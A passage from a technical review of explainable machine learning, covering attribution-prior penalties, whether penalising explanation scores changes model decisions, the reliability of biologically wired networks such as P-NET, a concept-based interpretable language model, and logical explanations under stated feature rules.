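For images, they assumed that neighbouring pixels should have similar effects:

Ω = Σ |φ_{i+1,j} − φ_{i,j}| + |φ_{i,j+1} − φ_{i,j}|

On small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the penalty made the attribution maps smoother. It also more than doubled accuracy on test images with strong added noise, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the gain on noisy images was small. A penalty on plain gradients also gave a small gain. The assumption that neighbouring pixels should have similar scores is questionable, since pixels on either side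 of an object's edge may need different ones.

For genes, the penalty uses a network whose links have weights W_ij:

Ω = Σ W_ij · (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

Here φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute score of gene i over all samples, and each link counts once. If two genes joined by a link of weight 1 have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is (0.8)² = 0.64. If both have scores of 0.5, the penalty is 0. It is also 0 if both have scores of 0, so the penalty doesn't require either gene to matter.

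Sharing credit between linked genes can improve predictions when the genes carry the same signal. Suppose two genes always have the same true activity, but each measurement has independent noise with variance s². The models 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 recover the same signal. The noise variance is 0.82·s² in the first model's output and 0.5·s² in the second's, so the second model is more reliable.

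Erion and colleagues tested the penalty on data from 218 leukaemia patients and 145 drugs, using a patient's gene activity to predict how much of a drug it takes to kill half of the tumour cells. On patients left out of training, the neural network with the penalty predicted significantly better than one without it. The improvement disappeared when a random network replaced the gene network, which is good evidence that the biological knowledge helped. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients gave no significant improvement. However, the significance test compared ten training runs, so it shows that the result does not depend on random starting weights but leaves open whether it would hold for another group of patients.

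The model's top genes also covered more known pathways, but this is weaker evidence because a penalty that spreads credit across linked genes tends to have that effect anyway.

For health records, the aim was a model that relies on few features, so that doctors need fewer tests. The penalty is −2G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

and p is the number of features. With two features, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give G = 0, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.4, and scores of 1 and 0 give 0.5. Minimising −2G therefore pushes scores apart, while the gene penalty pulls them together.

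Erion and colleagues trained networks to predict ten-year survival from 118 features, using only 100 patients for training and 100 for tuning. Over 200 repetitions, the Gini penalty gave more accurate predictions on the remaining patients than standard weight penalties or a gradient penalty. The models also looked sparser, but sparsity was measured using the same scores that training had penalised. Deleting the low-scoring features and checking whether predictions changed would have been a more independent test.

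### Learning which features should matter

Experts may know facts about each feature without knowing how those facts relate to its importance. A geneticist might know how often a gene mutates in a cancer, for example, but not how much this should count. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, train a second network to learn the relation. Their objective is

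average prediction error + λ · Σ_x Σᵢ | φᵢ(x) − g(mᵢ) |

where mᵢ lists the facts about feature i, and the second network g turns them into an expected importance. Training alternates between the two networks. One learns to predict the target with scores close to g's values, and the other learns to predict those scores from the facts.

In a synthetic test with two informative features and up to 1,000 noise features, the prior greatly reduced the harm from the noise. The prior used each feature's mean and standard deviation, which largely reveal which features are noise in this test, because the noise features all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

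In the two tests on real data, models predict a marker of Alzheimer's disease from gene activity in 1,742 samples, and the response to a leukaemia drug in 217 patients. The facts about each gene include whether it regulates other genes and how strongly it connects to them. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard error over five splits of the data.

| Model | Alzheimer's marker | Drug response |
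|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| With a standard (L1) penalty on its weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| With the facts as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| With a deep attribution prior, random numbers as facts | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| With a deep attribution prior, real facts | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

The real facts gave the lowest error in both tests, and random numbers gave little or no benefit. But the improvement over a standard penalty on the weights was smaller than the standard errors, so the evidence that the prior beats simpler methods is modest.

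Weinberger and colleagues can also inspect g to see what makes it predict that a gene is important. In the leukaemia test, the main factor was "hubness", which reflects how many other genes a gene is connected to. This agrees with earlier suspicions that hub genes drive cancer. The result would be stronger evidence if g had learned from measured effects of the genes, but g learned only from the scores of a model that was being trained at the same time to agree with g.

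Another problem is that the formula compares scores for individual patients, which can be positive or negative, with one number per gene. If a gene raises the prediction for some patients and lowers it for others, no single number fits both.

### How scores can change without the decisions

Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model, correcting the explanations should correct the model. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that the explanations are faithful. A penalty constrains only the explanation scores it includes, and training can lower those scores in several ways without changing the model's decisions.

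The simplest way to lower a penalty on gradients is to shrink the model's outputs. Dividing all of a classifier's outputs by 10, before they are converted into probabilities, divides their gradients by 10 and leaves the top class the same. Erion and colleagues noticed this problem with their image penalty and rescaled the scores before applying it. The Gini coefficient doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves it unchanged.

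A model can also be flat at the training examples and steep between them. Suppose the model that uses the hospital mark m becomes

x1 − x2 + 5·(3m² − 2m³)

Its gradient for m is 30·m·(1 − m), which is 0 both for scans with the mark (m = 1) and for scans without it (m = 0). The gradient penalty is therefore 0 on every scan, yet adding the mark raises the output by 5. Expected gradients would detect this dependence because they also measure the slope at values of m between 0 and 1.

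When features are correlated, even a real change in the model may not affect its decisions. In the earlier example of two identical temperature columns, models with different gradients gave the same output for every real row.

### Evidence from decoys and real images

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods of training with feedback on explanations. They measured how strongly each explanation highlighted the region that should not matter. The table shows their results for the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST and on ISIC19, a collection of skin photographs in which coloured patches are a known confounder.

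| Measure | Decoy MNIST, no penalty | Decoy MNIST, penalty | ISIC19, no penalty | ISIC19, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Highlighting in gradient maps | 23.1% | 0.0% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Highlighting in Grad-CAM maps | 38.7% | 13.3% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Highlighting in LIME maps | 59.8% | 32.1% | 63.6% | 58.9% |

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image using a network's internal feature maps. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy rose to the level of a network trained without decoys, so the model's decisions clearly changed. But highlighting of the decoy fell to zero only in the gradient maps, which the penalty had targeted. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explanation method. Gradient maps are therefore no longer a fair check on this model. The LIME maps may not be reliable either, since they still highlight the decoy even though it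 no longer hurts the model's accuracy.

On ISIC19, the maps improved but accuracy did not. Friedrich and colleagues count this as a success for the explanations. The result is also consistent with the objection that only the explanations changed. Alternatively, the model may have switched from the patches to another misleading feature. The researchers found one such feature in the maps, the dark corners of some photographs.

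The penalties were also tested with arbitrary masks, which contain no knowledge of where the decoy is. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points with arbitrary masks, compared with 19.9 with correct ones. But another method, CDEP, gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its improvement can hardly have come from the knowledge in the masks.

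In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) report results that strengthen the case that penalties can change decisions. They argue that a gradient at a single point is a poor training signal because it can change sharply nearby, so they penalise the largest gradient that an irrelevant feature has anywhere within a distance ε of the training example. If that gradient is at most δ, moving the irrelevant features by up to ε cannot change the output by more than δ · ε. In the hospital mark example, the gradient at m = 0.5 is 7.5, so this penalty would detect the hidden step if ε is at least 0.5.

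Finding the largest gradient exactly is too slow, so one version of the method calculates an upper limit for it. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that doesn't use the scores. It perturbs the irrelevant features and trains the model to be insensitive to the changes. The table compares these methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of test examples where the model does worst. This is a good test of behaviour because a model that relies on an irrelevant feature fails in groups where that feature no longer appears with its usual class.

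| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Perturbed features | Largest nearby gradient (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22% | 85% | 84% | 95% |
| Skin images with added decoys | 48% | 68% | 67% | 78% |
| ISIC skin photographs | 52% | 63% | 70% | 72% |
| Plant photographs | 53% | 65% | 72% | 82% |

All three methods changed the decisions on both real photographs and artificial decoys. The results on real photographs varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for the gradient penalty on plants. On the ISIC photographs, that penalty protected the worst group but reduced average accuracy across groups from 82% to 73%.

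### When the maps improve and accuracy falls

Explanation maps alone are not enough to judge a model, because they can improve while accuracy falls. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with outlines of the objects that should matter. For a vision transformer on the ImageNet-S dataset, two older penalties raised the share of images whose top-scoring region lay on the object from 87% to 91%, but lowered accuracy from 79% to about 70%.

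Their own method looks for small image regions that preserve the prediction when the rest of the image is hidden. If such a region lies outside the outline, the penalty lowers the model's confidence when only that region is visible and raises it when the region is hidden. Training therefore has to change the model's outputs, at least on partly hidden images. In five of six comparisons, maps from methods not used in training also moved towards the object.

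Chen, Sun and colleagues also trained models using the same outlines only to remove or swap the backgrounds of training images. Averaged over three models and two datasets, accuracy was 64.2% without outlines, 67.6% with random background removal and 68.6% with the attribution penalty. Random background removal therefore achieved about three quarters of the penalty's improvement without penalising any scores. Because the test images kept their usual backgrounds, accuracy on them can't show whether the model relies less on the background. Chen, Sun and colleagues caution that overlap between attributions and the outline does not prove that the model causally relies on the outlined area. Sarpong and Commey warn that judging explanations by this overlap confuses plausibility with faithfulness to the model, and that training on attribution scores does not replace tests of faithfulness.

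### Changing the feature and watching the output

The most direct test is to change only the feature that should not matter and see whether the output changes. Removing the hospital mark from a scan lowers the output of the model with the hidden step by 5, even though the gradient is 0 before and after the removal. If a model has stopped using the mark, its output stays the same. The test has to use new scans, ideally including some in which the mark appears with a diagnosis it does not usually accompany.

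In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) say that a bird classifier does not rely on the background if it gives the same label when only the background changes. They penalise the influence of concepts inside the network rather than the influence of input features. On a version of the Waterbirds dataset where background and bird type always matched in training, their method reached the highest worst-group accuracy the test allows. They also warn that the signal used in training can stop detecting the concept, so a low score from it is not enough to show that the model no longer relies on that concept.

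A convincing experiment would compare four models: one trained without a penalty, one penalised using the correct masks, one penalised using random masks of the same size, and one trained without a penalty on images altered using the correct masks. If the penalty changes only the explanation scores, the first two models will respond equally strongly to changes in the irrelevant feature. If the knowledge in the masks helps, the second model should perform better than the third. Comparing the second and fourth models would show whether penalising scores has any benefit beyond that of using the masks to alter the images.

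Accuracy on new data still needs checking, because a penalty based on true knowledge can make the model's decisions worse. In the example of the blood test and the noise sensor, a doctor might mark the sensor as irrelevant. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from using the sensor would reduce accuracy from 100% to about 69%.

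## Networks wired according to prior knowledge

In a knowledge-wired network, prior knowledge determines the connections, while an attribution prior penalises a network's scores and leaves its connections unchanged. Each unit inside a knowledge-wired network represents a named entity, such as a gene or a pathway, and two units are connected only if a database records a link between them. A high score for a unit should then point to a known pathway, whereas the hidden units of an ordinary network have no names. Researchers also call these models visible, knowledge-primed or biologically informed neural networks.

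### Building P-NET

Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced P-NET, one of the most prominent examples, in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*. It distinguishes metastatic prostate cancers from primary ones, which have not spread. The data came from 1,013 tumours, 333 of them metastatic.

For each gene, the network receives three values: whether the gene is mutated, whether the tumour has many extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost copies. These values feed into one unit for the gene. Gene units feed into units for narrow pathways, which feed into units for broader ones, following the hierarchy in the Reactome database. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, count 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways over six layers, while the original paper gives 3,007 pathways.

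To build such a layer, the software multiplies an ordinary layer's weights by a mask:

h_next = a( (W ∘ M) · h + b )

Here h contains the values of the units in one layer, W contains the weights, b contains a constant for each unit in the next layer, and a is the activation function. The mask M has a 1 where the database links two units and a 0 everywhere else, and ∘ multiplies W and M entry by entry. The network therefore has only the connections listed in the database, and their strengths are learned in training.

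Some branches of the Reactome hierarchy have fewer levels than others, so they don't fit neatly into a network's layers, and P-NET fills the gaps with dummy units. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, a review of 86 papers, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) point out that these units alter the information that passes through them.

P-NET reached an AUROC of 0.93. It also beat a fully connected network with the same number of weights, and the difference was significant with up to 500 training samples. The two networks also differ in how many connections each unit has, so this comparison doesn't show that the biological knowledge helped.

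### How P-NET ranks its units

Naming the units does not show which ones matter for a prediction, so Elmarakeby and colleagues rank them with DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input, then passes the resulting difference in the output back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. As in AttentioFuse and Pathformer, the scoring rule does not use the prior knowledge built into the network.

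Later models follow the same pattern. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces DeepLIFT with integrated gradients. *FR-BINN* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ranks the genes in a wired network for inflammatory diseases by both integrated gradients and Shapley values. The two lists of top genes overlap by more than 80%, which the paper presents as evidence that the results are reliable. But both methods scored the same trained network, so the overlap can't show whether a second training run would lead to the same top genes.

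P-NET's top genes included well-known drivers of prostate cancer, such as AR and TP53, and a less expected gene, MDM4. When Elmarakeby and colleagues disabled MDM4 in prostate cancer cells, the cells multiplied more slowly. This is good evidence that MDM4 matters in these cells, but weaker evidence for the network, because high amplification of MDM4 was also clearly more common in the metastatic tumours, and simply counting amplifications could have found the gene. The experiment did not test the pathway scores.

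### Different scores from the same data

A gene often belongs to several pathways, so its signal can reach the output by several routes. Suppose a gene with value g belongs to pathways A and B, and the output is the sum of the two pathway units:

output = a·g + b·g = (a + b)·g

The data determine only the sum a + b. Pathway A gets 90% of the credit if training ends with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, but 20% if it ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. The two networks make the same prediction for every patient, and the gene itself gets the same score in both.

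Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, found this problem in networks whose units represent the proteins and genes of a cell's signalling system. They simulated a network with two redundant units and trained it repeatedly. Across the runs, when one unit's score was high, the other's tended to be low (correlation −0.79). Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the scores much more consistent because the network could no longer rely on only one of the two.

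Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random seeds that set the starting weights. All the networks predicted about equally well. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not. In layers 5 and 6, the top unit of the published network ranked second in the retrained ones.

The scores were far less stable in DTox, a wired network that predicts whether a chemical is toxic. Correlations between retrained networks ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, where units with high scores in one network have low scores in the other. Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many training runs. Averaging removes the randomness of a single run, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the data. In the example with two pathways, the average might give A and B half the credit each, even if only one of them is involved in the disease.

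### Scores that come from the wiring

Averaging across runs also does not remove a bias that is the same in every run. Suppose all genes carry the same signal, and one pathway unit receives input from eight genes while another receives input from two. If every connection has a weight of 0.1, the first unit passes on 0.8 times the signal and the second 0.2 times. The larger pathway scores four times as high, although its genes are no more informative.

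Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured this bias with two control experiments, each using 51 networks. In one, they replaced the gene data with artificial values that made every gene mutated and amplified in all metastatic tumours and normal in all primary ones. Since every gene then predicted the tumour type perfectly, differences between the units' scores could come only from the wiring. Some units still scored much higher than others, and these differences were reproducible across runs.

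The other control kept the real gene data but shuffled the labels, so a tumour's label was no longer related to its genes. As expected, the networks performed at chance on new tumours. But the scores were again reproducible, and about as large as those from real labels.

| Training data | AUROC on new tumours | Correlation with the real scores |
|---|---|---|
| Equally informative genes | close to 1 | 0.25 |
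| Real genes, shuffled labels | close to 0.5 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that scores from meaningless labels account for about 23% of the variance in the real scores. Wiring may not explain all of this, because shuffling the labels does not change how often each gene is altered. A gene mutated in many patients is more useful to the network for fitting noise. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a gene unrelated to the outcome moved up P-NET's ranking as its mutation rate increased. The control with equally informative genes isolates the effect of wiring better, but its task is unrealistically easy.

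P-NET adjusts each score for the unit's number of direct connections. That would fix the example of eight genes versus two, but not the bias in deeper layers. A broad pathway with two sub-pathways of 50 genes each has as many direct inputs as one with two sub-pathways of five genes each, but it receives information from ten times as many genes. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that scores depended less on direct connections than on reachability (how many units can pass information to a given unit) and betweenness (how many of the shortest routes through the network pass through it).

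### Subtracting the control scores

To correct for these biases, Esser-Skala and Fortelny average each unit's score over the retrained networks and subtract its average score from the networks with shuffled labels:

corrected score = real score − control score

Before subtracting, they rescale the real and control scores to have the same distribution. A positive difference means a unit matters more than expected from its control score.

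AR stayed important after the correction, which fits the central role of androgen signalling in prostate cancer. MDM4 also had a positive score. TP53, one of the top genes before the correction, had a negative score. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that TP53 had ranked high because of the network's structure.

TP53 may still be important in metastatic prostate cancer. Elmarakeby and colleagues list it among the genes that earlier research had linked to metastasis. Subtracting the control scores can hide the relevance of a well-connected gene. The rescaling also gives the real and control scores the same average, so the corrected scores average about zero. Some units must therefore have negative scores even if every unit matters.

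As a further check, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. This drop would be expected if the correction had removed a bias common to all four networks. However, different cancers may also share real causes of metastasis, and the correction could have removed some of their contribution to the scores, so the corrected scores are not necessarily more accurate.

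Miller and colleagues came closer to testing accuracy. They split real prostate cancer patients into two groups at random and planted extra mutations of one gene in one group's data. Whenever P-NET predicted the groups better than chance, it ranked the planted gene first. This result is reassuring for strong signals from single genes, but it doesn't test pathway scores, which are the main reason for wiring the network this way.

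### Do real pathways predict better than random ones?

If the biological knowledge improves predictions, a network with real pathways should predict better than one with random connections. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, made this comparison for 15 published models. Their random versions kept the number of connections per unit but changed which units were connected. The researchers trained each version 20 times on different splits of the data.

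The random version did significantly better in three models, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. The table shows seven of the models. The C-index is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by survival, and R² is the share of variance the model explains.

| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
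| PINNet | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN | AUROC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| Pathformer | F1 score | 0.609 | 0.587 to 0.614 |
| DeepKEGG | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 (significantly better) |
| pathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 (significantly better) |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 (significantly better) |

The random versions used settings that researchers had chosen for the real pathways, which should have put them at a disadvantage. Caranzano and colleagues also tried 30 other random wirings for five of the models, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular wiring. They suggest that these models benefit from having few connections, regardless of which ones. But the statistically significant differences are tiny, so the results don't show that random wiring is meaningfully better.

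Other comparisons favour real knowledge. *Reusability report* (Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reproduced P-NET and found a clear drop in performance with random connections, according to Selby and colleagues. This contradicts the P-NET result in the table. The disagreement may be partly due to how the connections were randomised, since a random network that doesn't preserve the number of connections per unit also loses the hubs. In tests by Glettig and colleagues, P-NET had a median AUROC of 0.91, but the randomly wired network, a fully connected one and two traditional methods all exceeded 0.85.

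The strongest evidence that real connections help comes from a different kind of model. In *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology*, Evans and colleagues (2024) use a graph of interactions between molecules to predict how cells respond to disturbances. The real graph improved performance by 24% on average over a random one (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 40.1%). The model beat several other neural networks even with random connections, so its design helps too. The direction of an interaction may matter more for predicting the effects of a disturbance than pathway membership does for classifying tumours.

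In Erion and colleagues' leukaemia experiment, the benefit of an attribution prior also disappeared when a random network replaced the gene network. Prior knowledge can therefore improve predictions, but there is no good evidence that it does so in most of the pathway models Caranzano and colleagues tested.

### Does the wiring improve the explanation?

Real pathways could make a network easier to understand even if they don't improve its predictions. For individual genes, the wiring seems to make little difference to how well explanations pick out those already linked to disease. With real pathways, 21 of DeepKEGG's top 100 features were known tumour-related genes, compared with 20 with random connections. In PINNet, genes linked to Alzheimer's disease scored significantly higher than other genes with either real or random wiring. These results don't show whether the wiring matters for explanations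 at the pathway level, because the hidden units of a randomly wired network have no biological meaning to compare.

Glettig and colleagues found that P-NET's pathway scores varied less between runs than the scores of hidden units in a random network, and they see this as a sign that the connections capture relevant biology. But Esser-Skala and Fortelny also got reproducible scores with shuffled labels, so stability can come from the wiring alone. Repeating the comparison with shuffled labels would show how much of the stability comes from the wiring. For genes, random forests and support vector machines gave more stable top-20 lists than any of the neural networks.

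Adding useful information to a network's inputs can change its importance scores without changing its accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added inherited variants to P-NET's data on tumour mutations, its predictions did not improve. But BRCA2, in which inherited mutations are known to contribute to metastasis, rose from 388th to 78th in importance among 4,854 genes. It may have risen partly because the added data gave it more inputs, and a control with shuffled inherited variants could test this.

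The database may also contain errors. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added 100 random connections to a network of signalling proteins. During training, these connections shrank more than those from the database, as long as the penalty on large weights was strong enough. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model. Training can weaken a false connection, but in most wired networks it can't add a missing one. Missing links also did more harm than false ones when Michiels and colleagues tested errors in causal graphs.

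Controls of this kind are still rare. Of the 25 models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed in 2023, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one other, DTox, had been compared against shuffled labels. Of the 86 papers that Selby and colleagues reviewed, 54 compared their model with a neural network that used no biological knowledge, but only 22 compared it with other wired networks. Selby and colleagues conclude that no study has conclusively shown that the activity of the named units reflects both the data and the biological wiring.

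Researchers still treat the wiring itself as an explanation. *lncAPNet enables the deciphering of lncRNA–mRNA connections in patient transcriptomic data* (2026) describes predictions from PASNet, an older wired network, as "interpretable and explainable". In the tests by Caranzano and colleagues, PASNet had an AUROC of 0.600 with real pathways and 0.608 with random ones.

### Training a language model to use named concepts

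The wiring limits which inputs a unit can receive, but it doesn't make the unit measure what its name suggests. A unit called "cell cycle" can compute any function of its inputs that helps the prediction. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use labelled examples, rather than wired-in facts, to train internal variables of Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to represent named concepts.

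They argue that post-hoc methods fail because ordinary training rewards good predictions and does nothing to make explanations valid. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal values, can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders, which break internal values into simpler features, can find different features when trained again with a different random seed. They also raise the familiar objections that gradients reflect only tiny changes to the input and that methods that replace missing words create unrealistic inputs.

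Madsen and colleagues therefore require a faithful score to predict what happens when someone changes the scored item, and they require the changed input to be of a kind the model has trained on. They accept that post-hoc methods can meet these conditions in principle. Users can also check the predicted effect on any finished model by making the change. The advantage of special training is that the conditions can hold by design.

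Building the model required a list of concepts and a way to label text with them. Madsen and colleagues had one language model tag 44 million passages, which gave about 14 million different tags. They grouped these into 80,000 clusters, removed incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad themes to narrow technical topics. A second model then labelled the training text.

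In Steerling-8B, the score of each possible output word y, before conversion to a probability, is a sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept explains. Suppose the concept "cooking" contributes 2.0 to the score for "oven", "electronics" contributes 0.5 and the unexplained part is 0.3. Removing "cooking" and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score from 2.8 to 0.8. This calculation needs no approximation because the last step of the model is a sum.

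Madsen and colleagues score input words by hiding one at a time and measuring how the output changes. The model was trained to fill in randomly hidden words, so inputs with a hidden word resemble its training data. This avoids the unnatural inputs that affect integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values. But hiding one word at a time, like mutating DNA one letter at a time, can miss redundant information.

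Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance from adding concepts did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately, and relied more on them and less on the unexplained part.

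These results show that a capable language model can compute much of its output from named variables, but they don't guarantee that each name describes everything its variable contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also contains information about gender. The sum would still correctly predict the effect of removing the variable, but a reader would not learn that gender played a part. The sum also doesn't explain how the model derived its concepts from the input words.

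To test the concept names, a study showed nine participants lists of words typical of texts with a given concept. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. In a second test, names that other people gave the same lists scored no better than the automatic ones. However, the word lists came from the labelled texts, so the study shows that many concept names make sense for the texts, but not that the model's internal variables match those names.

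Madsen and colleagues also argue that a fixed list of concepts makes explanations less arbitrary, because every training run uses the same vocabulary. P-NET also used the same pathway names in every run, yet importance still shifted between its units. Concept labels should limit such shifts because they give each variable its own training signal, but importance could still shift between related concepts such as "cooking" and "kitchen equipment". Esser-Skala and Fortelny's controls would test this. One could train several smaller versions of the model from different starting weights and compare their concept scores, then train another with shuffled concept labels to see which scores remain high without meaningful names.

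## Logical and counterfactual explanations under stated rules

People disagree about what an attribution score should mean. A logical explanation instead pairs a set of features with a precise claim about the model, which software can prove or refute. The claim covers all inputs, so users can add their knowledge by stating which inputs are possible.

### Two kinds of logical explanation

Let f be the model and v the instance. A sufficient reason, which the literature calls an abductive explanation, is a minimal set X of features whose values guarantee the prediction:

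for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features whose change could alter the prediction:

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

In both cases, "minimal" means that the claim fails if one removes any feature from the set. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of two features is 1. When both are 1, each feature alone is a sufficient reason, and the only contrastive explanation contains both. Every contrastive explanation shares a feature with every sufficient reason, because a change that leaves a sufficient reason untouched cannot alter the prediction.

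These definitions treat every combination of values as an input, including impossible ones. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues add a set of rules R to both definitions in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022):

- Sufficient reason: for every input x that obeys R, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v).
- Contrastive explanation: there is an input x that obeys R, with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

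To find a sufficient reason, the software starts with all features and tries to drop them one at a time. Each time, a logic solver searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If there is none, the feature stays out. The stated rules are extra conditions that any counterexample must meet. The method needs a model that can be written as logical formulas.

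### The census example

Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small model that predicts income from census data. It goes through three steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the person is married, predict at least $50,000.
2. If the person is male and his role in the household is not "husband", predict less than $50,000.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

A separated man whose household role is "not in family" gets the lower prediction at step 2. If all combinations of feature values are possible, the only sufficient reason is his marital status, role and sex together. If the reason left out his marital status, he might be married, and step 1 would apply.

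If we add the rule that a man with the role "not in family" is always separated, his sex and role determine his marital status, so they are enough to guarantee the prediction. Without the rule, changing only his status to "married" was a contrastive explanation. The rule makes that change impossible, so Yu and colleagues instead give the larger set of status and role. Changing both would make him a married husband.

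That set is minimal only if we also add the rule, from another of their examples, that husbands are married. Without that rule, changing his role to "husband" while he stays separated would be enough.

| | All combinations possible | With both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {status, role, sex} | {role, sex}, {status, sex} |
| Contrastive explanations | {status}, {role}, {sex} | {sex}, {status, role} |

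The first rule is doubtful because it comes from a table of six people, only one of whom has the role "not in family", and a man who has never married could also have that role. The weaker rule that a man with this role is not married would shorten the explanation just as well.

### Why the two kinds change in opposite directions

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction for every allowed input. Rules exclude some inputs, so a set that was sufficient without them remains sufficient, though some of its features may become unnecessary. A contrastive explanation requires an allowed input with a different prediction, and rules can exclude that input. Because rules never add inputs, they cannot make the smallest contrastive explanation smaller.

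Rules can also create sufficient reasons that look odd. In an example by Yu and colleagues, a model returns the majority value of three features a, b and c, which are 1, 1 and 0. Without rules, the only sufficient reason is {a, b}. Under rules where a and b are always 1 when c is 0, {c} is also a sufficient reason, even though c is 0 and the model returns 1.

A rule linking features can make some contrastive explanations disappear entirely. If a model returns whether a + b + c is odd or even, changing any one feature alters the prediction. Under the rule a = b, a and b must change together, which never affects the result, so {c} is the only contrastive explanation left.

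### Experiments with mined rules

Yu and colleagues prepared 62 datasets from 24 public ones, making several versions of many of them by grouping numerical values into four, five or six intervals. The 62 datasets are therefore not independent tests. The models were decision lists (like the census model above), boosted trees and small neural networks with at most 64 units per hidden layer.

For each value of each feature, a solver searched the data for short if-then rules that predict that value from the other features without exception. It found an average of almost 2,000 rules per dataset when rules were limited to size five. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for decision lists on four datasets.

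| Dataset | Sufficient reason, no rules | Sufficient reason, rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Compas | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

For neural networks on the Adult data, the smallest sufficient reason shrank from 7.51 to 3.00 features. Each explanation took less than 0.2 seconds on average, but these models are tiny by current standards.

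Whether the shorter explanations are still correct depends on the rules. On held-out data, the rules were about 99% accurate on average. At that accuracy, a new row would break about 20 of 2,000 rules on average, although a few unusual rows could account for most of the violations. A rule that applies to only 2% of rows can also be 99% accurate overall while being wrong half the time it applies. Rules found by chance cause the same problem here as false functional dependencies do in RelShap.

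Each false rule weakens the guarantee, because the solver excludes real people who break that rule. If the instance itself breaks a rule, the guarantee can become meaningless, because fixing the features that break the rule leaves no possible input, and the set then counts as sufficient for any prediction.

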